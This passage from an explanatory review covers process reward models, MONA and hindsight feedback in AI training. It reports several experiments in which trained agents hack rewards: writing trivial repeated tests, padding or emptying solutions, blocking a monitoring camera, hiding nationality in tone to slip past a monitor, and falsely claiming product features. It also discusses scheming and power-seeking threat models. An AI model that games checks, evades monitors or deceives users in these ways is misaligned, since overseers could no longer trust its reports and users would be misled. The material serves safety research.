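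A model can also judge steps directly. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate steps as good, neutral or bad, alongside rollout labels. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends a model judge for cases such as conversations, where each rollout would need a real user, but notes that the labels will be noisier. These labels don't require anyone to observe an outcome, but their quality depends on the judge.

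### Checking the same step sixteen times

Rahman and colleagues tried to improve a model judge's labels by asking it repeatedly. In their paper, which they have since revised, one model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems. A larger model checked each solution sixteen times without seeing the correct answer, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the researchers kept one check that agreed with the majority on every step, then trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer on these examples.

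Voting helps if the checks make different mistakes. For example, if each check has an independent 70% chance of being right about a step, the majority vote of fifteen checks will be right about 95% of the time. If all of them share a misconception, voting won't correct it.

The researchers tested the scorer on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b is the accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer can't do well by approving or rejecting everything.

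| Source of the labels, or judge | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as the judge, with no further training | 61.9 |
| Scorer trained on single checks | 63.9 |
| Scorer trained on checks made with the known answer | 66.4 |
| Scorer trained on sixteen checks and a vote on each step | 67.5 |

The 1.1-point lead over the labels made with known answers is small, but it is notable that knowing the answers didn't help. According to the paper, a checker who knows the answer judges steps by it, approving flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in those that don't. The researchers also labeled 788 steps themselves without looking at the automatic labels. Their labels matched the voted labels on 89% of steps and those from single checks on 76%.

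They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the scorer's judgments. Their best version averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained on whether its final answers were correct. Some of these benchmarks are small, and the lead on each of the two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, is only one problem. But the overall lead doesn't seem to be luck, since averaging over sixteen attempts per problem gives a similar one, about 45% to 41%. The researchers also tried random rewards as a control and found no improvement.

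The 67.5 and the 47.4% belong to different scorers. The scorer with an F1 of 67.5 judges each step without explanation, and the policy trained with it reached only 44.1%. The policy that reached 47.4% trained with a version that writes out its reasoning before each verdict and has a slightly lower F1 of 65.7.

For the 47.4% result, the scorer checked every step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was correct. The reward was that verdict rather than a sum of step scores, so it is better described as a careful prediction of the outcome than as approval of each step. The policy received the reward only if the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

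The researchers added this restriction because, without it, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer approved the appended solution, so the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell nearly to zero.

Rewarding individual steps led to other kinds of gaming. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of steps that the scorer approved, and the policy learned to split simple arithmetic into more and more steps. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the policy put its entire solution into one step.

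Step scores did help in one variant, which gave credit to a step only when the verdict on that step matched the verdict on the whole solution. A policy trained this way averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a policy trained only on the whole-solution verdict. But it also padded its solutions with extra steps unless the researchers penalized them.

### High scores and almost no right answers

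Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a much worse result when they trained policies on step scores alone. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using one of two publicly available scorers in each run. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, though the two runs failed in different ways.

The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success at each step, so the researchers used its last score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they rewrote its solutions to new problems in different words without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the increase came from wording. The rest did not necessarily come from better mathematics,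 since a scorer can also overrate bad content.

The Qwen scorer is designed to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence made no mathematical claim that could be false, so the minimum rule, which had correctly rejected the flawed storage solution above, gave it the maximum reward.

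These results look hard to reconcile with ScalePRM's, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, already fine-tuned on 113,000 worked solutions | 1.5-billion-parameter general model |
| Training problems | 17,000 | One year of AIME problems |
| Scorer | 14 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning about each step | 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, outputs numbers |
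| Reward | Verdict on the whole solution | Last or lowest step score |
| Added checks | Exactly one answer, with nothing after it | None described |

No one has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The check for an answer would have stopped the Qwen policy from collapsing into an empty sentence, but probably not the Skywork policy from producing elaborate, wrong solutions. The small model may also have been a poor candidate for any such training. If it almost never solves an AIME problem, training has few good solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a comparison run with rewards for correct answers, which would have helped settle this.

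Gadetsky and colleagues isolated part of the difference by building two scorers from the same model and the same solutions. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other learned without step labels or correct answers, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after each step, with several solutions considered together.

When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the human-labeled scorer, the model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With their own scorer, trained without labels, training finished without signs of reward hacking. A general-purpose model of the same size eventually hacked both scorers. The result therefore depends on both the scorer and the model being trained, and human labels don't guarantee a reward that is safe to train on. The researchers say they can't fully explain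 why their scorer held up better.

A scorer's accuracy at finding mistakes doesn't reliably predict how well it works in training either. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their scorer may be worse at finding mistakes than the best supervised ones. In the ScalePRM experiments, too, the scorer with the lower F1 produced the better policy. A company that chooses a scorer by its benchmark score could easily pick one that fails in training.

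One common safeguard is to mix in rewards for correct answers on a small share of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues tried this with 10% of the data, following earlier researchers who had concluded that hacking is otherwise inevitable. Both using this safeguard and noticing the failure in the first place require correct answers for some of the problems. In the runs by Tiwari and colleagues, and in the version of ScalePRM without format checks, the reward curve alone would have looked like a great success, and only the accuracy figures revealed a problem.

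### Why mathematics is the easy case

A mathematical solution contains everything needed to check it. Whether one line follows from the previous one doesn't depend on who will use the result or what happens later. A careful reader with enough time can in principle find every error, and a second reader can confirm it. The scorers still failed in the ways described above, which is discouraging for subjects where a written solution omits information a checker needs.

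Mathematics is also a favorable case because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a wrong step normally makes the right answer harder to reach. In other fields, bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users and they report being more satisfied. The researchers therefore expect training on outcomes to encourage sound steps less reliably in those fields. Their finding that an outcome-trained scorer learns to check the steps may not hold there either, since checking the steps would be less useful for predicting the outcome.

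Neither of the later studies fills this gap. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics. Rahman and colleagues tested only mathematics, though they suggest that their method could work in open-ended fields because it needs no correct answers. It could produce labels there, but checking whether the labels were good would be much harder.

Researchers have begun to apply step scoring to agents that use tools, where the important facts are often outside the transcript. Sixteen checks of the storage agent's ninety-day rule would all evaluate the same line. Some might flag that the rule ignores who else could need the files, and if most did, the vote would catch the problem. But if the checkers have no information that other teams keep archives there, they will agree that the step is fine, and their agreement will make the label look more reliable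 than it is.

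## Training one step at a time on a supervisor's forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later saving to the score for the storage agent's ninety-day rule, so even a perfectly accurate score would not by itself determine what the agent learns. MONA leaves the saving out, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a reward hack several steps ahead, even one the supervisor would never have noticed. But MONA doesn't make the supervisor better informed. Critics ask what happens when her forecasts are wrong, and whether training on single steps produces an agent that thinks only one step ahead.

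### The two objectives

When training adjusts what an agent does at step i, the two methods maximize different quantities (strictly, their expected values):

| Method | What training maximizes at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … |
| MONA | rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ |

Here rᴵ is the *immediate reward*, the task's reward for that step alone, which is often zero until the last step. The other term, rᴬ, is approval, the supervisor's forecast of the step's usefulness. Without approval, the agent would have no reason to take steps that help only later, such as finding a file's owner before deciding whether to delete it.

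In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can make an agent take account of the future. In "foresight-via-optimization", training reinforces early steps that turn out to lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. In "foresight-via-reward", a supervisor gives higher rewards to steps she expects to be useful. MONA keeps only the second kind, so training favors long-term plans only if they make sense to the supervisor.

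Farquhar and colleagues change the training procedure only slightly. After collecting a batch of runs, they cut each one into single-step runs, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on the result with a standard algorithm.

Approval can come from a person, a set of written rules, a model of human ratings, or a research project that takes months. It must not depend on what the step led to. Even replaying the rest of the task with a separate, fixed model can bring the hacks back. In the discussion under the blog post, one author makes a small exception for agents that use a computer. He would let the supervisor see an action's immediate result, such as the page a click opens, to avoid silly mistakes.

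### Two tests for idle files

This example reuses the earlier choice between a strict and a loose rule for idle files, with new invented numbers and γ still equal to 1. Test A is the strict rule, and Test B is the loose one, which would mark files that another team needs.

| | Approval of the test | Later reward for the saving | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
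| Test B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

B scores higher than A under ordinary training (1.6 to 1.3) but lower under MONA (0.6 to 0.8). Nobody detected the harm, and the lost files don't appear in the table. The reviewer may have marked B down just because it looked careless.

Ordinary training also counts her scores, but it counts the saving too. It therefore favors A only if she prefers A by more than 0.5, the difference between the two savings, whereas under MONA any preference for A is enough. Discounting later rewards doesn't help much either, since ordinary training still favors B whenever γ is above 0.4. Step scores alone therefore don't stop multi-step reward hacking if earlier steps are still trained on later rewards.

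MONA still rewards the deletion step for the saving. If nobody checks which files get deleted, the agent could write test A, get approval, and then learn to delete files that don't meet the test. MONA doesn't address this kind of reward hacking, which happens within a single step.

### What the theorem establishes

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to make the claim about incentives precise. Arrows run from each action to the state of the world it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to the reward the agent receives there. An agent has a *control incentive* on some quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective.

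The theorem compares the two methods at the moment when the agent takes action aᵢ:

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the run.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive on the state that aᵢ directly produces, and on the immediate reward and approval for that step. It has none on any later state or reward.

The proof traces the arrows. For any later reward rⱼ, the ordinary agent's diagram contains the chain

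aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so everything along it is worth controlling. Under MONA, the states still affect one another, and the choice of test still determines which files disappear. But later rewards don't count toward the objective for aᵢ. No chain that passes through a later state ends at a reward that does count, so the incentive is absent.

When writing its test, the ordinary agent can therefore gain by influencing next month's reported saving, while the MONA agent can gain only by influencing how the test looks to the reviewer now. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the MONA agent could do this by misleading the reviewer.

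The proof depends on the diagram being right. If later events affected the approval, the correct diagram would have an arrow from them to a reward that counts, and the incentive would return. The proof also covers only what training rewards, and an agent may end up with goals that training never rewarded.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on tasks in which an early step could set up a later hack. In their main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then wrote the program. The setup imitates a developer who has to rely on an AI system to help measure the system's own work.

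The rewards were as follows:

- **Tests:** Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct. A test earned 1 point if it was both, 0.3 if it was only one of the two, and 0 otherwise. The average counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. The instructions to the checker didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered.
- **Program:** The score was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

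Both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the program could reinforce how the model had written the tests.

The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with separate tests that the agent never saw. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

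At first, the programs contained obvious mistakes, and one returned the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents had improved, but their tests had started to differ. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing just a space.

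By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. The tests were correct, and its program passed them all by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a constant.

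Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, while the MONA agent did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its agent never found the hack.

This result is puzzling because a score for correctness doesn't discourage the MONA agent from writing trivial tests, which can be perfectly correct. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, offered two explanations in an interview (Filan, 2025). The first was that the model didn't tend to write trivial tests before training, and training at least wouldn't push it toward them if they scored the same as fuller tests. The second, which he thought was the main reason, was that the checker also tended to score fuller tests higher, although its instructions were only about correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

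Lindner regards this preference as realistic, since a person who can't judge tests well would still find ten identical ones strange. That seems fair, but it means MONA had some help from the reviewer. The experiment shows that a vague preference for the better step can be enough once later rewards stop competing with it. It is weak evidence about cases where the supervisor has no preference or prefers the worse step. If the reviewer had scored tests A and B equally, the choice under MONA would have depended on the agent's existing tendencies.

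Reward hacking still occurred within single steps. Some programs listed the ten test inputs and returned the expected answer for each instead of solving the problem. These programs are long, so the penalty on long code discouraged them. Lindner said this hacking was more common under ordinary training than under MONA, but he couldn't explain why. He argued for accepting single-step hacks because an agent has fewer ways to trick its supervisor in one step than in ten, and less opportunity to move into situations that people don't understand.

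A second experiment used the same model on simulated loan applications. Ordinary training led the agent to base its decisions on information that a monitor penalized it for mentioning, but training with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an auction task, which they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to have the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such arrangements but never settled on one, and they ended up competing just as they did under MONA. The researchers blame difficulties with the training setup, but the result still shows that ordinary training can miss a multi-step hack that would earn more reward.

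### The camera and the boxes

In a simpler experiment, the researchers varied the optimization horizon. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

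To generate the supervisor's approval, the researchers worked out the best policy under a different reward that gave 1 for the first box and subtracted 1 for the second. They used this well-behaved policy's expected future reward as the supervisor's forecast, and added random noise to imitate a worse supervisor. The MONA agent has a horizon of one step, while an ordinary agent's horizon covers the entire run.

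With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents with short horizons often failed, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could perform well without hacking if the horizon was chosen well. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

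The harder the hack is, the further ahead an agent can safely look. In a version with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it began to hack. Outside a toy grid, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

The researchers also trained a neural network on the two-box version. When they started it from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA does more than steer the agent away from ever trying the hack.

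The approval in this experiment is rather favorable to MONA, because it came from a policy that the researchers had designed to behave well, and its errors were random. A real supervisor's errors are more likely to be systematic. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that other teams use a storage system will misjudge the same kinds of file every time.

### Foreseeing the gain but not the harm

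The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against this kind of training in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, before MONA had its name. One of his arguments, as Filan retells it, is that a supervisor who judges a step by imagining where it leads can be fooled by a reward hack she has only imagined. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and shows her the first paragraph. She imagines the finished book, which will be pro-AI propaganda. Either the propaganda persuades her or she doesn't recognize it and notices only that the book will sell. She approves the paragraph, and training reinforces the first step of a plan she would have rejected if she had understood it.

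Lindner agreed that an agent with such a plan could score well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to produce one, because each step has to earn approval by itself and the early steps of a reward hack usually look odd. Filan replied with a story that he admitted was unrealistic. In it, an AI system that designs chemicals finds one by chance that makes people slightly woozy. The supervisor foresees that she will feel good and approve of it later, so she approves of it now. A slightly stronger version then gets a slightly higher score, and so on. Lindner conceded that MONA would fail in this story.

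They agreed that MONA is at risk when a supervisor can foresee a good result but not the bad way in which it comes about. For the looser idle-file test, the possibilities look like this:

| What the reviewer foresees about test B | Effect on her approval |
|---|---|
| Neither the larger saving nor the lost files | B gets no extra credit |
| Both the larger saving and the lost files | She marks B down |
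| The larger saving but not the lost files | She marks B up |

Lindner considers the last case less likely than the others, because it requires someone who predicts the future well yet doesn't notice that the path to it is bad. That judgment is plausible for elaborate schemes such as tampering with a camera, but much less so for ordinary side effects. A reviewer can easily see that a looser test will delete more files and save more money, but she may not know who needs those files. If she scores tests in proportion to the saving she expects, she would give B the higher score, and MONA would then train the agent to destroy the files just as ordinary training would.

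Delegation causes a similar problem. An agent might propose handing the job to another program or to a company, with instructions to cut costs. The supervisor may correctly predict that costs will fall without being able to tell how. Lindner said the team has no general answer to how approval should handle such cases.

The agent can also influence the forecast by explaining why a step is a good idea before the supervisor scores it. This might help her recognize a good strategy that she wouldn't have thought of, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expects training to make the explanations gradually more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them.

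Karnofsky replies that proposing steps that look better than they are isn't the kind of behavior that leads to an AI catastrophe, and Byrnes, who reports this reply, is inclined to agree. This is a reasonable argument about losing control of AI, because training still doesn't reward the agent for gaining influence over the world. But the team that needs the archive could still lose its files to a proposal that looks better than it is.

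### Goals that training never rewarded

Ngo also raised the possibility that an agent trained on short-term rewards will think about the long term anyway, just as an employee paid by the day can still plan for retirement. Farquhar and colleagues accept this point and note that if developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

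Byrnes develops the worry by asking what the agent learns to do inside a single step, provided that it does a substantial amount of thinking there. To produce a proposal that auditors will like, it helps to be good at:

- planning ahead and breaking a problem into subgoals
- inventing new strategies, which nobody else has to understand as long as the final proposal makes sense
- predicting how an auditor would react to each possible proposal
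- noticing what it is confused about, so that it can think harder about it

An AI system would need much the same abilities to use a proposal as the first move in a plan of its own. It would also need a long-term goal, which it could acquire through *goal misgeneralization*, where training leaves a system with a goal that fits its rewards but differs from the one its designers intended. Such a system might behave properly throughout training and then suddenly try to seize power. Byrnes thinks MONA solves the problem of misbehavior that escalates because training keeps reinforcing it, but it isn't meant to solve this one. He also isn't reassured that the system has practiced planning only inside its box, because it could apply the same skills elsewhere.

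Karnofsky agrees that goal misgeneralization could still cause trouble, but he considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Byrnes mostly shares this optimism about a system that learns almost everything by imitating human writing and only a tiny fraction through reinforcement learning. Such a system would make the kinds of plans people typically make, which don't include coups against humanity. But its safety would then come from the imitation, and a lot of unsupervised brainstorming between proposals might undermine that safety. His view depends on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he leaves readers who expect something closer to today's language-model agents to judge for themselves.

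Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the *episode*, the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards. He thinks this applies even if the training uses short episodes to induce long-term optimization. MONA seems to fit this description, because it uses one-step episodes and rewards each step for being useful later. The experiments so far can't show whether this is a real problem, since they measured what agents did in small tasks and not what goals they had.

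In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe one way this failure might happen. An agent could reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Reinforcement learning wouldn't reward this, but an agent that does well in other respects might also think it is a good idea. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but they call it a reasonable concern.

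An appendix to their paper, titled "No Guarantees", shows that the argument has gaps even if training works perfectly. The early steps of a multi-step hack might be the ones the supervisor likes best, so the agent could reach the hack by accident. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less total reward. In a three-step example, an agent that considers only the next reward gets a total of 91, while one that considers the next two gets −91.

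Farquhar and colleagues argue that reaching a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, because long strategies that look good but are bad are hard to find. This may be true of sophisticated deception. But Test B is a looser version of a sensible rule, and an agent could easily arrive at it without searching.

### How long a step should be

Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues say a step must be too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage, and short enough for the supervisor to evaluate accurately. Within those limits, Lindner recommends making steps as long as possible, because a longer step lets the agent find better strategies. For a research task that takes a day, he suggests letting the agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach is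 good.

He would find the limits by reasoning about what harm a model could do in a given time and testing how well supervisors catch problems over different lengths of work. A step can also be too short. In the discussion under the blog post, a co-author says that if each action is a single click, a step should probably contain about a hundred of them. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that a strongly superhuman system might need very short steps, and that nobody knows how restrictive this would be.

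A step's duration is not always a good measure of what it can do. The storage agent can permanently delete an archive with a one-second command. A developer could make listing the files and deleting them separate steps, and keep deleted files recoverable for a year, but she would have to realize that deletion is the dangerous part. Limits on actions also don't address Byrnes's concern about how much the agent thinks before it acts.

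In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, since people could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They expected MONA to become more important once systems could hack their rewards in ways that people couldn't detect or fix.

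Lindner pointed out that developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually optimize one response at a time, which is roughly what MONA does. Applying the method to agents that work through long tasks is still untested. The researchers tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. By the time they discussed the blog post, the core team had moved on to other work and was encouraging others to run more realistic tests. In June 2025, Lindner said realistic demonstrations were still the follow-up he most wanted to see. He expected them to be much easier by then, because agents had become competent enough for the training to improve them.

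## How outcome information gets back into step approval

MONA works only if the supervisor's approval doesn't depend on what a step led to. However, a supervisor who never sees results may go on approving bad steps for years. Showing her some results could help her correct this, but training can then reward the hacks MONA is meant to prevent.

The two tests for idle files show how easily this happens. The reviewer forecast 0.8 for the strict Test A and 0.6 for the loose Test B, so MONA favored A. Suppose the company decides her forecasts are too subjective and sets approval equal to the saving reported later. A now gets 0.5 and B gets 1.0, so training favors B. The agent still trains on one step at a time, but the approval for each step now depends on the later reward.

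This can happen even when the reviewer relies mostly on her own forecast. If a fraction w of the approval comes from the reported saving and the rest from her forecast, A gets 0.8 − 0.3w and B gets 0.6 + 0.4w. B's approval is higher than A's once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The storage examples below are additions to their list.

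1. The supervisor predicts how she would finish the job herself, and approves steps that would help her do so. The agent gains only by making a step look useful for a plan she could carry out. It gets no credit for a clever test that she wouldn't know how to use, so this is also the most restrictive option.
2. The supervisor predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. The agent gains by improving her opinion of the step. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so she can approve of more strategies. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models.
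3. The supervisor delegates the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent gains by impressing the predictor. Traders who realize that Test B will produce a large reported saving will bet on it, and the market price won't tell her that the saving comes from deleting other people's files.
4. The supervisor finishes the job herself from that point, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases approval on the reward she gets. The agent gains nothing from a hack she would almost never complete. It does gain by nudging her into completing one unknowingly, for example by labeling a list of files "safe to delete".
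5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the supervisor bases approval on the consequences. The agent gains by influencing anything in the simulator that raises the final reward. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives no reward for hacks that depend on features it lacks.
6. The supervisor lets the whole job play out in the real environment and adds up the later rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The agent can gain by influencing every later state and reward, so MONA has no benefit.

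The rollout labels that developers use to train process reward models belong near the bottom of this list, because they also come from finishing the task and checking the result.

The prediction market lets outcome information into step approval before anyone has observed an outcome. A market that predicted savings perfectly would give A 0.5 and B 1.0, the same scores they would get if the company waited for the bill. The first two methods are therefore safe partly because the supervisor forecasts what she wants, which may differ from what the company will measure. They lose that protection if she scores tests by the saving she expects.

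### Steering a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the fourth method in their loan task. The agent read an invented loan application and rewrote it to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent could therefore raise its score by conveying nationality in the rewrite in a way the monitor didn't detect.

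With ordinary training, the agent learned to do this through tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, was labeled for acceptance in the data. The agent described her finances favorably in its rewrite. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. Across the dataset, changing the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

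In a further experiment, the researchers kept MONA's one-step training but changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each rewrite and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The frozen model's weights never changed, so the agent couldn't develop a private code with it. But the model already responded to tone, so the agent learned to make its rewrites more or less favorable depending on nationality, and the loan decisions depended on nationality again.

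Freezing the second model blocks hacks that require both the agent and that model to learn. In a separate analysis of ordinary training, the researchers found that the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later found a better one that needed more. Freezing doesn't block hacks that use a reaction the second model already has, and people also have many predictable reactions.

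### Letting raters see what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite of MONA. They think the forecast is the weak point, because someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating her expectations, and an AI system can raise those by exaggerating. They propose simulating what would happen if she followed the advice, then asking for her rating.

The researchers tested this on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot knew the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customer, chose what, if anything, to buy, and judged which of two conversations gave better service. In one version it judged immediately, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out.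 The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

They calculated the customer's true benefit as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Reinforcement learning with immediate ratings produced a shopping chatbot whose satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but whose average benefit was −0.71. With ratings given after the outcome, the average benefit was 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other chatbot told the truth.

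The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two chatbots trained by another method. Each person got a shopping requirement and chose which questions to ask, and the chatbot gave answers written in advance. People rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
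|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading advice and that seeing the outcome can correct this.

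The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, the average benefit was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues say this works because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can change what she believes about a television without changing whether the simulated television has 8K resolution.

### Whether both can be right

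Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method addresses flattery, a single-step hack, but that hindsight can bring back the multi-step hacks their own work is about. For highly capable systems, they think it will be safer to keep outcomes out of approval and use other methods against single-step hacks. One such method is *scalable oversight*, which gives supervisors tools or AI assistance to help them judge better.

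The two results are compatible, though the number of steps explains only part of the difference. The shopping chatbot's text influenced a customer's decision, the loan agent's text influenced a frozen model's decision, and in both experiments the result determined the reward. But the simulated outcome in the shopping task included what mattered, whether the television had the required feature. The reward in the loan task left out the rule against using nationality and was higher when the agent broke it.

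The storage example shows the same thing. Suppose losing the other team's files is a harm of 0.7, in the same invented units as the saving.

| Basis for approval | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's forecast | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reported saving | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reported saving minus harm from lost files | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Hindsight that covers only the saving gives the wrong answer, and including the lost files corrects it. A simulator's designer would have to include the other team to produce the last row, and she would then already know most of what the reviewer needed to know.

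Hindsight also has to cover enough later steps. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps, the error from the steps she doesn't see is at most proportional to γᴺ⁺¹, where γ is the discount on later rewards. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, a rater who sees one month ahead could miss up to 81% of the largest possible difference in value between two runs. Seeing nine months ahead reduces this to 35%. The proof assumes that she observes the actual rewards during that time. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages, which MONA is meant for.

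Neither team tried both kinds of feedback on a task where the agent could both flatter the rater immediately and set up a hack for later. For now, hindsight feedback seems better when the AI system gives advice once and the relevant facts soon become clear. It is riskier when an agent keeps acting and can influence the outcome that the rater will see.

### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

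An agent can also influence approval by interfering with how its score is recorded. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score. The two actions will sometimes be the same by chance.

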